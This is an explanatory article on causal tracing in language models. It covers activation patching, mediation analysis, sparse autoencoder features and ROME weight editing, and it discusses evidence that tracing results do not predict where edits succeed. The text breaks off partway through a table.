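# Causal tracing of facts in language models and its use as a baseline for ranking features

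## What are a stored fact, a transformer layer and a feature?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model matter when the model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), together with ROME, a technique that changes a single fact by editing the model's weights. In their running example, a GPT model continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". GPT-2 XL, the main model in their experiments, has 1.5 billion parameters and computes many intermediate numbers even for this short sentence. Researchers need a way to find which part of the model supplied the answer and, if they rank the parts differently, a way to show that one ranking is better.

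Checking a ranking has become harder since 2022. Researchers now rank tens of thousands of small units inside a model, and some report a "ROME-style" ranking as the baseline that a new method has to beat. How useful that baseline is depends on what it computes, which takes some background to explain.

### The grid of hidden states

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the vectors in sequence, with each layer updating every vector. Meng and colleagues draw this as a grid with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each cell holds a hidden state, the vector for one token after one layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a prompt of eight tokens has 384 hidden states.

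At each position, a layer adds two terms to the existing vector:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and h(0) is the token's initial vector plus a vector that marks its position. A layer never overwrites h(l−1). It can only add to it, though what it adds may cancel something already there. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the formula: the state after any layer equals the initial vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added up to that point. (The formula omits a normalisation step, which for a given input mostly rescales the terms.)

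Attention moves information between positions. For each token, an attention head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from every available position, converts the similarity scores into weights, and computes a weighted sum of the positions' "value" vectors. In GPT models, the available positions are the token's own position and earlier ones, so the state at "Needle" can depend on "Space" but not on "city".

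The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the longer vector are the MLP's neurons.

The model computes its answer from a single cell, the last layer's state at the final token, "of", which it converts into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The name "Space Needle" ends several positions earlier, so whatever an MLP adds there can change the prediction only if attention in a later layer carries it forward.

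*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "canonical picture" of how models recall facts. In this picture, information about the subject gathers at the last token of its name. Attention passes information about the relation to later positions and retrieves the object from what the MLPs have supplied. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised case in which MLPs combine the first name with the surname at the token "Jordan" and then add associated facts such as "plays basketball".

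The residual stream is a sum, but its terms are not, in general, separate contributions to the answer. The model computes each later term from a stream that already includes the earlier ones, so removing one term changes the later ones.

### What it means to locate a fact

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A factual association is the link from the subject and relation to the object. One tests for it by giving the model a prompt that expresses s and r and measuring the probability it gives to o.

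Storing a fact in this sense is narrower than what people usually mean by knowing something. The link runs in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. They also did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

The claim that the Seattle fact "is at layer 15" could mean three different things. It could mean that a state there carries the information, so that an observer who had the vector could work out "Seattle" from it. It could mean that the state affects the answer, so that changing the vector changes the prediction. Or it could mean that a weight in that layer stores the fact. Weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from prompt to prompt. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

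Researchers usually test whether a state carries information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from recorded activations. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports experiments on models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but copying activations at any single position into another run transferred the task 0% of the time. The probe's accuracy therefore did not mean that any one position was decisive. The result also doesn't show that the model ignores the information, because the transfer did work once the intervention covered nearly all the positions.

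The mismatch can also occur in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, which process images, on a counting task. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens that cover the objects flipped the prediction, even though probes found little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from those tokens, but swapping them no longer affected the prediction.

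A hidden state can affect the answer even if its layer doesn't store the fact. A hidden state exists only while the model processes a prompt. If changing it changes the answer, the information may have come from that layer's weights, or it may have come from somewhere else and passed through the layer.

A fact may also not be stored in any single weight or layer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for minimal sets of layers that must process a subject's name before the model can give the right answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, newer models whose layers follow the same additive formula. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one other set of layers that sufficed. The phrase "the layer that stores the fact" therefore probably misdescribes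 many facts.

### Recording a model and changing it

An observational score uses only activations recorded while the model runs normally. An interventional score requires changing an activation, rerunning the rest of the model and measuring how the output changes.

Someone who wants to know which circuit breaker feeds the kitchen lights could flip the breakers one at a time and see when the lights go out. She could also log the current through every breaker for a week and rank the breakers by how much their readings vary. The water heater would probably rank first, since it draws a lot of power and switches on and off all day. The log would be good data about how the house uses power, but the ranking wouldn't show which breaker feeds the kitchen lights.

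Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the distinction using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung covers associations in recorded data, the middle rung covers the effects of deliberate changes, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been changed. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

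In their worked example, activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, so refusal is decodable there. But an earlier layer might encode some other concept that causes both those activations and the refusal. Replacing the activations and measuring how the refusal rate changes would show whether they cause the refusal, at least for the prompts tested.

The results of interventions can be misread. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion to the same region. Similarly, when researchers remove attention heads from a transformer, later components partly compensate. A part may therefore have been active even if removing it has little effect. A large effect shows that the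 output depends on the part, but not what the part computes.

Researchers can check any ranking of a model's parts by intervention, however the ranking was produced. They change the top-ranked parts, separately change an equal number of randomly chosen parts, and compare how much the model's answer changes in each case. A ranking based on observation may pass this test, but it needs to be tested before anyone reads it as a list of causes.

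### From layers and neurons to features

Meng and colleagues intervened on large units, namely whole hidden states and the whole output of an MLP or attention module. The vector at the end of "Space Needle" may encode which city the Space Needle is in, that it is a tower, and that a name has just ended, so restoring the vector would restore all three at once.

Single neurons don't work well as a smaller unit because many are polysemantic, meaning that each activates strongly for several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

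A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations recorded at one place in the model. Given an activation vector x, it computes

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The upper line is the encoder, which turns x into a much longer list z. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The lower line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the entries that remain. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus, in the standard version, a penalty on the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them towards zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder column at one, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the columns to match, without making z any sparser.

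A feature is one unit of this network. It has an activation value on each input, z_i, and a fixed direction in the model's activation space, column i of W_dec. Observational scores record the activation value. Knowing the direction also lets us intervene on the feature, for example by removing its contribution. If the feature has the value 4 at some token, we subtract four times its direction from the residual stream.

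*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared features with neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are". Human raters found the features easier to interpret. Fewer than 100 nodes in the feature-based account explained most of the model's performance on the task, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

That comparison somewhat favors the features, because the nodes included the SAEs' reconstruction errors, the part of each vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. Each error counts as one node but is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, the model's performance dropped severely, so the features did not contain everything the model used.

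SAEs have other weaknesses. Barez and colleagues say that 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may almost never activate. Hu and colleagues point out that the decomposition is not unique, since SAEs from separate training runs can differ in their individual features while covering much the same space. A feature is therefore a useful unit to test, but it may not be a natural part of the model.

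Recording a feature's activation is also different from intervening on it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, studied SAE features in two Gemma 3 models answering multiple-choice questions. Classifiers using features at the prompt's last token separated wrong answers from right ones with a mean score of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

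The researchers then selected features, largely for how well they predicted errors, and changed them one at a time. On the tokens of the question and the answer options, changing the selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active features, so predicting errors was a weak guide to influence there. It was misleading at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, because the selected features shifted the margin between the right answer and its strongest alternative by less than the random ones did (0.154 against 0.237).

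The number of features adds to the difficulty. The SAEs in that study had about 16,000 or 65,000 features at a single layer, whereas all of GPT-2 XL has 384 hidden states for a short prompt. Rerunning a model for every feature on every prompt takes much more compute than calculating a score from recorded activations alone.

### ROME is the editor, causal tracing the locator

Both procedures come from the same 2022 paper, and people have since started to mix up their names. Causal tracing changes the model's activations but not its weights. It corrupts the model's representation of the subject, restores one hidden state, and scores that state by how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

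ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) edits a model's weights and doesn't produce scores. It treats the second matrix of one MLP as a memory that maps "key" vectors to "value" vectors (unrelated to the keys and values in attention). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a key that represents the subject at its last token and searches for a value that makes the model predict "Paris". It then adds a correction to the matrix so that the key yields the new value while other keys yield nearly the same values as before. The correction is called "rank-one" because it is the product of two vectors. The user has to choose the layer beforehand, and Meng and colleagues based their choice on their tracing results.

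Their code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, is named after the editing method, though it lists causal tracing and ROME as separate items. Teaching material has blurred the two further. *Causal Localization*, a Northeastern University course page, includes an exercise in which students apply "ROME-style causal tracing" to puns, without any editing. This shorthand does little harm as long as tracing takes place, but the label doesn't guarantee that it does. In at least one 2026 paper, the "ROME-style" baseline ranks features by how much their activations vary.

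## How does causal tracing find the states that carry a fact?

Causal tracing runs one model on one prompt in three ways and compares the probability of the right answer each time. In Meng and colleagues' example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the right answer is "Seattle".

### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual. The researcher records the probability of the correct object, o, and stores every hidden state in the grid.

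In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the subject's name before the first layer starts. The model converts the tokens into their initial vectors, and the researcher adds random noise to those that belong to the subject:

h_i(0) → h_i(0) + ε, where each entry of ε comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ

Here i runs over the tokens of the subject's name, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings (the vectors it looks up for each token), measured over a sample of text. Noise with three times this spread hides much of what distinguishes one name from another. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model can still predict that the answer is a place.

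The corrupted-with-restoration run starts from the same noised vectors. When the model reaches one chosen cell of the grid, say layer 15 at the last token of the name, the researcher overwrites the hidden state there with the one stored from the clean run. The later layers then compute as normal from this clean state and the damaged ones around it. The researcher repeats the run for each cell to give every cell a score.

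The scores are differences between probabilities:

total effect = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

indirect effect = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

The total effect belongs to the prompt and measures how much damage the noise did. The indirect effect belongs to one cell.

The result is known in advance for some cells, so only the others can provide new information. Tokens in a GPT model cannot attend to later ones, so any token before the subject has the same state in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring that state has no effect. The model computes its prediction from the last layer's state at the last token, so restoring that state brings back the clean probability exactly.

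A single draw of noise might by chance push the model towards or away from the answer, so Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten draws for each prompt. An eight-token prompt in GPT-2 XL therefore requires 3,840 restored runs. They averaged the results over many facts to get the average total effect and, for each kind of cell, the average indirect effect. Prompts differ in length, so they grouped token positions by role, such as "last subject token" or "last token of the prompt".

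### A worked example

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. GPT-J splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the last subject token is "le". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise added to the subject. The total effect is the difference, 0.922.

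Suppose restoring some state at "le" raised the probability to 0.462, a number made up for illustration. The indirect effect would be 0.462 − 0.001 = 0.461. Hase and colleagues also divide the indirect effect by the total effect to get the fraction restored, which here is 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5. A fraction of 0 means the restoration had no effect, and 1 means it undid all the damage.

Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect makes a difference when we average over facts. Suppose a second fact has a clean probability of 0.10, a corrupted one of 0.02 and a restored one of 0.06. Its fraction restored is also 0.5, but its indirect effect is only 0.04, so the Space Needle fact would count more than eleven times as much in a plain average of indirect effects. That average mostly reflects facts whose probability the noise lowered a lot. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*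 (Park and Jo, 2026) averages the fractions instead, because total effects varied widely across the models it compares.

### Where the method comes from

Tracing is an application of causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. The standard example comes from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001. A drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the effect that goes through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from a patient but giving as much aspirin as the patient would have taken with the drug:

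indirect effect = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

E is the average over patients, Y is recovery, x is treatment with the drug, x* is no drug, and Z(x) is the aspirin the patient would take under treatment. The same formula gives the indirect effect in causal tracing when x is the clean subject, x* is the noised subject, Z is a hidden state, and Y is the probability of the right answer.

Pearl built on work in epidemiology. His "natural" direct effect covers everything that bypasses the intermediate step. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had defined the same effect in 1992 and called it the "pure" direct effect.

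These quantities are hard to measure in people. Nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, so much of Pearl's paper deals with the assumptions under which other data can stand in. A language model doesn't have this problem, because we can run it on the same sentence as often as we like under any condition. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, made this point when they applied the method to gender bias in language models. For "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and set individual neurons to the values they had taken under "man", to see which of them moved the ratio. (They tested attention heads on other sentences, where they changed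 "she" to "he" and compared two possible continuations.)

Meng and colleagues applied mediation analysis to facts, using noise instead of a changed word. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) uses the same three runs on the model SpiritLM and describes mediation analysis as a standard tool for language models.

The general technique is more commonly called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call copying a clean state into a corrupted run "denoising". They advise against the name "causal tracing" because some people use it for the version with Gaussian noise and others for any denoising. They also stress that denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore an answer. Testing whether a state is necessary requires copying a corrupted state into a clean run. The two tests can give different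 results, so a high score in causal tracing doesn't show that the state was necessary.

### What happened in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete correctly. To find them, they had the model continue prompts built from CounterFact, their dataset of factual statements, and kept the cases where it generated the correct object before any other capitalised word. They then used the text up to that object as the prompt for tracing.

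Selecting known facts is important because noise can do little to worsen a prediction if the model already can't predict the answer. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* when they traced judgments such as whether soil absorbs oil. GPT-2 models did poorly on the task without further training, and their traces showed no pattern. Clear patterns appeared after fine-tuning on the task.

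Across the 1,000 facts, the average probability of the correct object was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The paper reports an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows the main results of restoration, with layers numbered from 0. For MLPs and attention, the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at once.

| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect (points) |
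|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | about 8.0 |

The hidden states with large effects formed two clusters. One is in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues call it the late site and found it unsurprising, since the model is about to output its answer there. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token. Although several words and more than half of the layers separate this site from the prediction, restoring one clean vector there undid nearly half of the average damage. The effects came mainly from MLPs at the early site and from attention at the late site.

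The size of the early peak is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting figures. The main text reports a rise of 8.7 points, but the appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would be a rise of about 6.5 points. Either would be a large share of the 18.6-point total effect, so the broad finding holds, but the exact size of the peak is unreliable.

Averages also hide much of the variation between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the restored probability averaged 19.5%, well above the average for any fixed layer. Some of that gap comes from picking the maximum of many noisy numbers. In some prompts the last subject token hardly mattered. The decisive token was "Windows" for the developer of "Windows Media Player", "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", and "Madame" for the place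 where Madame de Montesson died. In another prompt, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to guess that the person played the piano mainly from the word "performing".

The first two exceptions make sense if the model retrieves a fact as soon as it has processed enough of the name. The "Madame" case looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about a particular woman. Tracing gives a high score in both cases because it measures how much restoring a state brings back the answer, whether the model recalled the fact or guessed.

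### Why ten layers at once?

Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module had a negligible effect in general. The formula for the residual stream explains why a whole hidden state does so much better. Write Δ for the clean value minus the corrupted value. Restoring the hidden state after layer l changes the stream at that token by

Δh(l) = Δh(0) + Δattention(1) + Δmlp(1) + … + Δattention(l) + Δmlp(l)

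Restoring one MLP output changes the stream by only one of these terms, Δmlp(l), and leaves the rest of the damage in place. Park and Jo also give each layer's small contribution as the reason for restoring several layers together.

Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at one token, from four layers below the centre of the window to five above it, with fewer at the edges of the model. Together, the ten clean outputs have a large enough effect to detect. Restoring the best window of MLP outputs for each prompt raised the probability to 23.6% on average, not far below the 27.0% in the clean run.

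Restoring a window of layers reduces the resolution. A peak "centred on layer 17" comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, and neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so the curve would look smooth even if only two or three of the MLPs mattered. This method also can't distinguish ten small contributions from one that needs a few others to have any effect. The MLP result therefore supports a claim about a range of layers, not about layer 17 specifically.

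The table's rows also measure different things, so the 6.6 for a window of MLPs is not a share of the 8.7 for a hidden state. The hidden state at layer 15 contains MLP outputs from layers 0 to 12, which the window leaves out, and the window contains outputs from layers 16 to 22, which come after that state. Comparing 6.6 with 1.6 is fairer because both figures come from ten layers at the same token.

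### Why the effects don't add up

The indirect effects of all the cells don't sum to the total effect, and there is no reason they should. So an indirect effect of 8.7 out of a total effect of 18.6 doesn't mean that 47% of the fact is at layer 15.

Adding up the indirect effects of different states counts the same information more than once. The final state at the last token has an indirect effect equal to the total effect, 18.6 points on average, because restoring it restores everything. Adding the 8.7 points from the early site gives 27.3, which is more than the total, because the same information passes through both states on its way to the output and is counted in full at each. Neighbouring layers at one token overlap in the same way, since most of what is in the residual stream after layer 14 is still there after layer 15.

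Components that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. Suppose the model gives the answer only if components A and B are both clean. Restoring both brings the answer back, but restoring either one alone does nothing, so each has an indirect effect of zero. If either A or B is enough, each has an indirect effect equal to the total effect, so their indirect effects add up to twice the total.

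They also describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the head's output alone fails because the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already reflects both words. Denoising therefore tends to find the places where the model has finished combining information and to miss the earlier steps. This may partly explain why the end of a name stands out in causal tracing, because it is the first position where a GPT model can combine the whole name.

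The effects of changing components separately sometimes add up to approximately the effect of changing them together, but this has to be checked. Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects of single neurons on gender bias in GPT-2 XL summed to 2.9, whereas changing all the neurons together had an effect of 225.2 (both figures are proportional changes in the ratio between the two pronouns). For attention heads, on a different dataset, the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model they tested. Pearl showed that even with a single intermediate step, the effect through it and the effect around it don't generally sum to the total effect unless the system is linear, and a transformer is far from linear.

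An indirect effect is therefore best read only as a measure of how much a state would help if everything else started out damaged.

### Severing the MLPs

Restoring a hidden state shows that it matters, but not what the model does with it afterwards. A clean state at layer 5 might already contain "Seattle", or it might contain only a clean representation of the name, which the MLPs in later layers need to produce "Seattle". Layer 5 would get a high score in either case.

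Meng and colleagues separated these cases by cutting the MLPs out of the path:

1. They ran the model on the noised prompt and recorded the output of every MLP at the last subject token.
2. They ran it again and restored one clean hidden state at that token, as in ordinary tracing.
3. In this second run, they forced the MLPs at that token to give their recorded, corrupted outputs, so the clean state could not influence them.
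4. They compared the indirect effect with the one from ordinary tracing.

If the effect vanishes, the restored state worked through the later MLPs at that token; otherwise, it didn't need them. Pearl's paper provides the theory behind this test, which measures a path-specific effect by blocking some routes from cause to outcome and leaving others open.

In GPT-2 XL, freezing the MLPs removed the effect of states in the lowest layers but left most of the effect of states in higher layers. Freezing the attention modules instead did not produce this difference between layers. This suggests that the MLPs between the lowest and higher layers turn a representation of the name into something that later parts of the model can use to answer.

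Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, traced 501 facts in GPT-J and found that attention at the last subject token had a strong effect in the earliest layers, which they hadn't seen in GPT-2 XL. This left open whether attention was supplying the facts, and severing resolved the question. Severing attention at that token didn't shift the curve of indirect effects, whereas severing the MLPs produced a large gap that shrank after layer 8. They concluded that the early attention probably assembles the pieces of the name and isn't an important part of recalling the fact. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, repeated the test on Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and found the largest gap between severing MLPs and severing attention at layers 3 to 10.

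The severing results are limited in two ways. A frozen MLP keeps adding the output it computed for the garbled name, which may push the model towards a wrong answer. Some of the lost effect could come from that interference rather than from the absence of the right output. The researchers also froze MLPs at only one token, so MLPs at later positions could still help the model get from "Space Needle" to "Seattle".

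### Other noise and other models

In probably their most useful robustness check, Meng and colleagues tested whether the last subject token stood out only because it was the last damaged one, which would make the early site an artefact of the method. They added noise to the token after the subject as well. The effects became somewhat smaller, as one would expect when the model has more trouble reading the relation, but the early peak stayed at the last subject token.

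They also varied the noise itself. With a standard deviation of σ instead of 3σ, the total effect became very small, which left too little of a gap in which to measure anything. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ did enough damage for tracing to work, as did Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, though both had smaller effects than the standard setting. The choice of 3σ is thus a practical one, and nothing in mediation analysis singles it out. (Other ways of corrupting a prompt, such as swapping in a different subject, raise further issues.)

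The early MLP site appeared in every other GPT-type model the researchers traced (GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX), though it peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention had a more visible role in the first layers at the last subject token. The researchers suggested that this may be because these models have fewer layers in which to read the name. In GPT-NeoX, restoring states at only the earlier subject tokens made the correct answer less likely, on average, than leaving the whole name corrupted.

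All of these models read from left to right, which alone makes the end of the name special, since no earlier position has access to all of it. Park and Jo also tested masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using context from both sides and so could assemble "Space Needle" at either word, or at neither. They traced two of them, LLaDA and Dream, alongside Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, using the same three runs and the same 3σ noise. All four had an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by MLPs, and a late site dominated by attention. LLaDA is the better evidence, since its developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and may have inherited the pattern. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even on facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

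### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used these results to propose a mechanism for how GPT models recall facts. Early layers build up a representation of the subject at the last token of its name. Each MLP in the middle layers takes this representation as input and outputs properties that the model has memorised about the subject. The outputs accumulate in the residual stream at that token. Attention in the higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

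The hypothesis places a factual association in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. The evidence is strongest for the token, at least on average, because the peak there remained after the change in corruption and appeared in many models. The evidence for MLPs over attention is also good, since it comes from both the windows and the severing test. The evidence about layers supports only a broad range.

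Meng and colleagues further conjectured that the order of the middle layers doesn't matter, so any of their MLPs could store any fact equally well. They based this on other researchers' earlier finding that exchanging a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. The tracing results don't test the conjecture, and Meng and colleagues tried to test it with the ROME weight edit.

Causal tracing leaves open whether the middle MLPs supply the fact or only the subject. Noise on "Space Needle" destroys the name and everything the model derives from it, so a restored state could help by carrying "Seattle" or by identifying the building clearly enough for later layers to find the city. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching detects whatever differs between the clean and corrupted runs. Here only the subject differs, since both runs contain the words "is in the city of". Causal tracing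 is therefore good evidence about where information about the subject travels. Concluding that the middle MLPs contain the link from the Space Needle to Seattle requires a further inference about the model's weights, which are the same in all three runs.

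## Does the traced location show where the fact is stored?

Causal tracing intervenes on activations, so Meng and colleagues used ROME, which edits weights, to test whether the traced location stores the fact. If a middle-layer MLP stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, editing that MLP's weights should make the model put the building in another city. The edit should hold when someone rewords the prompt, and it should change only this fact, so the model should still put Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

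### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME edits the MLP's second matrix, W, which serves as a memory. W can hold many pairs of keys and values as long as WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the matching values. To add a fact, ROME adds one pair (k\*, v\*) while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible.

To get k\*, ROME runs the model on text that ends with "Space Needle" and records the neuron activations of the chosen MLP at the last subject token, since these are the input to W. Words before the name affect these activations, so ROME averages the activations over 50 short random openings.

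To find v\*, ROME adjusts the MLP's output vector at the last subject token by gradient descent to make "Paris" more probable. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model doesn't also start describing the building as, for example, a museum. The weights stay fixed during this search.

The last step has an exact solution. ROME needs the matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\*, which is

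Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ measures how the keys vary together, and Meng and colleagues estimate it once from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by v\* − Wk\* multiplied by the ratio

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The ratio is 1 when k = k\* and should be close to 0 for the keys of unrelated subjects, so the edit can change one subject and leave the others mostly unchanged.

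### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, which pairs each true statement with a false one that the model initially finds unlikely. They edited the false statement into the model and computed three percentages. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is how often the old object remains more probable than the new one for similar subjects, for which the old object is still correct. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score reduces it sharply.

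| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

ROME's combined scores were more than 20 points above those of any other method tested. The edits also affected longer generated text. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that he had invented the first vaccine. Its description of the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer did not change.

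Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalisation to paraphrases peaked at the 18th layer, within the range that tracing had identified. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested whether the agreement holds for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They measured a layer's tracing effect as the largest fraction restored at any token. They also edited each fact with ROME at nine layers between 1 and 28, including layer 6, the default for GPT-J.

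Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

If an edit raised "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95, for example, the score would be 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at that layer was −0.13, so these facts were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. The correlation was near zero at most other layers. Edits to layers 4–9 could also change many facts whose largest tracing effects were at layers 1–3 or 16–20.

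Hase and colleagues then used regressions to measure how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explains. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. Once we know the edit layer, tracing the fact barely improves our prediction of whether the edit will work.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from the last layer's low scores. The other layers' scores are so close to the maximum that they leave tracing little to explain. But the results are similar for the paraphrase score, which is harder to predict. Layer alone explained 27.9% of its variance, tracing alone 0.1%, and both together 30.3%.

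The finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for another dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting clean states to zero instead of restoring them in a noised run. They also repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case the finding arose only because most facts are so spread out that any edit hits part of them. For these 74 facts, tracing added only 0.2 points to the variance explained.

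Meng and colleagues missed this because they compared two averages. Suppose the trace of one fact peaks at layer 3 and the trace of another at layer 9, but both facts are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average trace could then peak near layer 6 too, and the averages would agree even though each fact's trace peaked three layers away from the best one to edit.

### Making the edit more like the trace

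Tracing also differs from ROME in that it starts from a damaged subject and restores the true answer, while ROME starts from an intact subject and inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues tried to reduce this difference with four variants of the editing task, running each with ROME, with MEMIT (its successor, which spreads an edit over several layers), and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

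| Editing task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing adds to the variance explained (points) |
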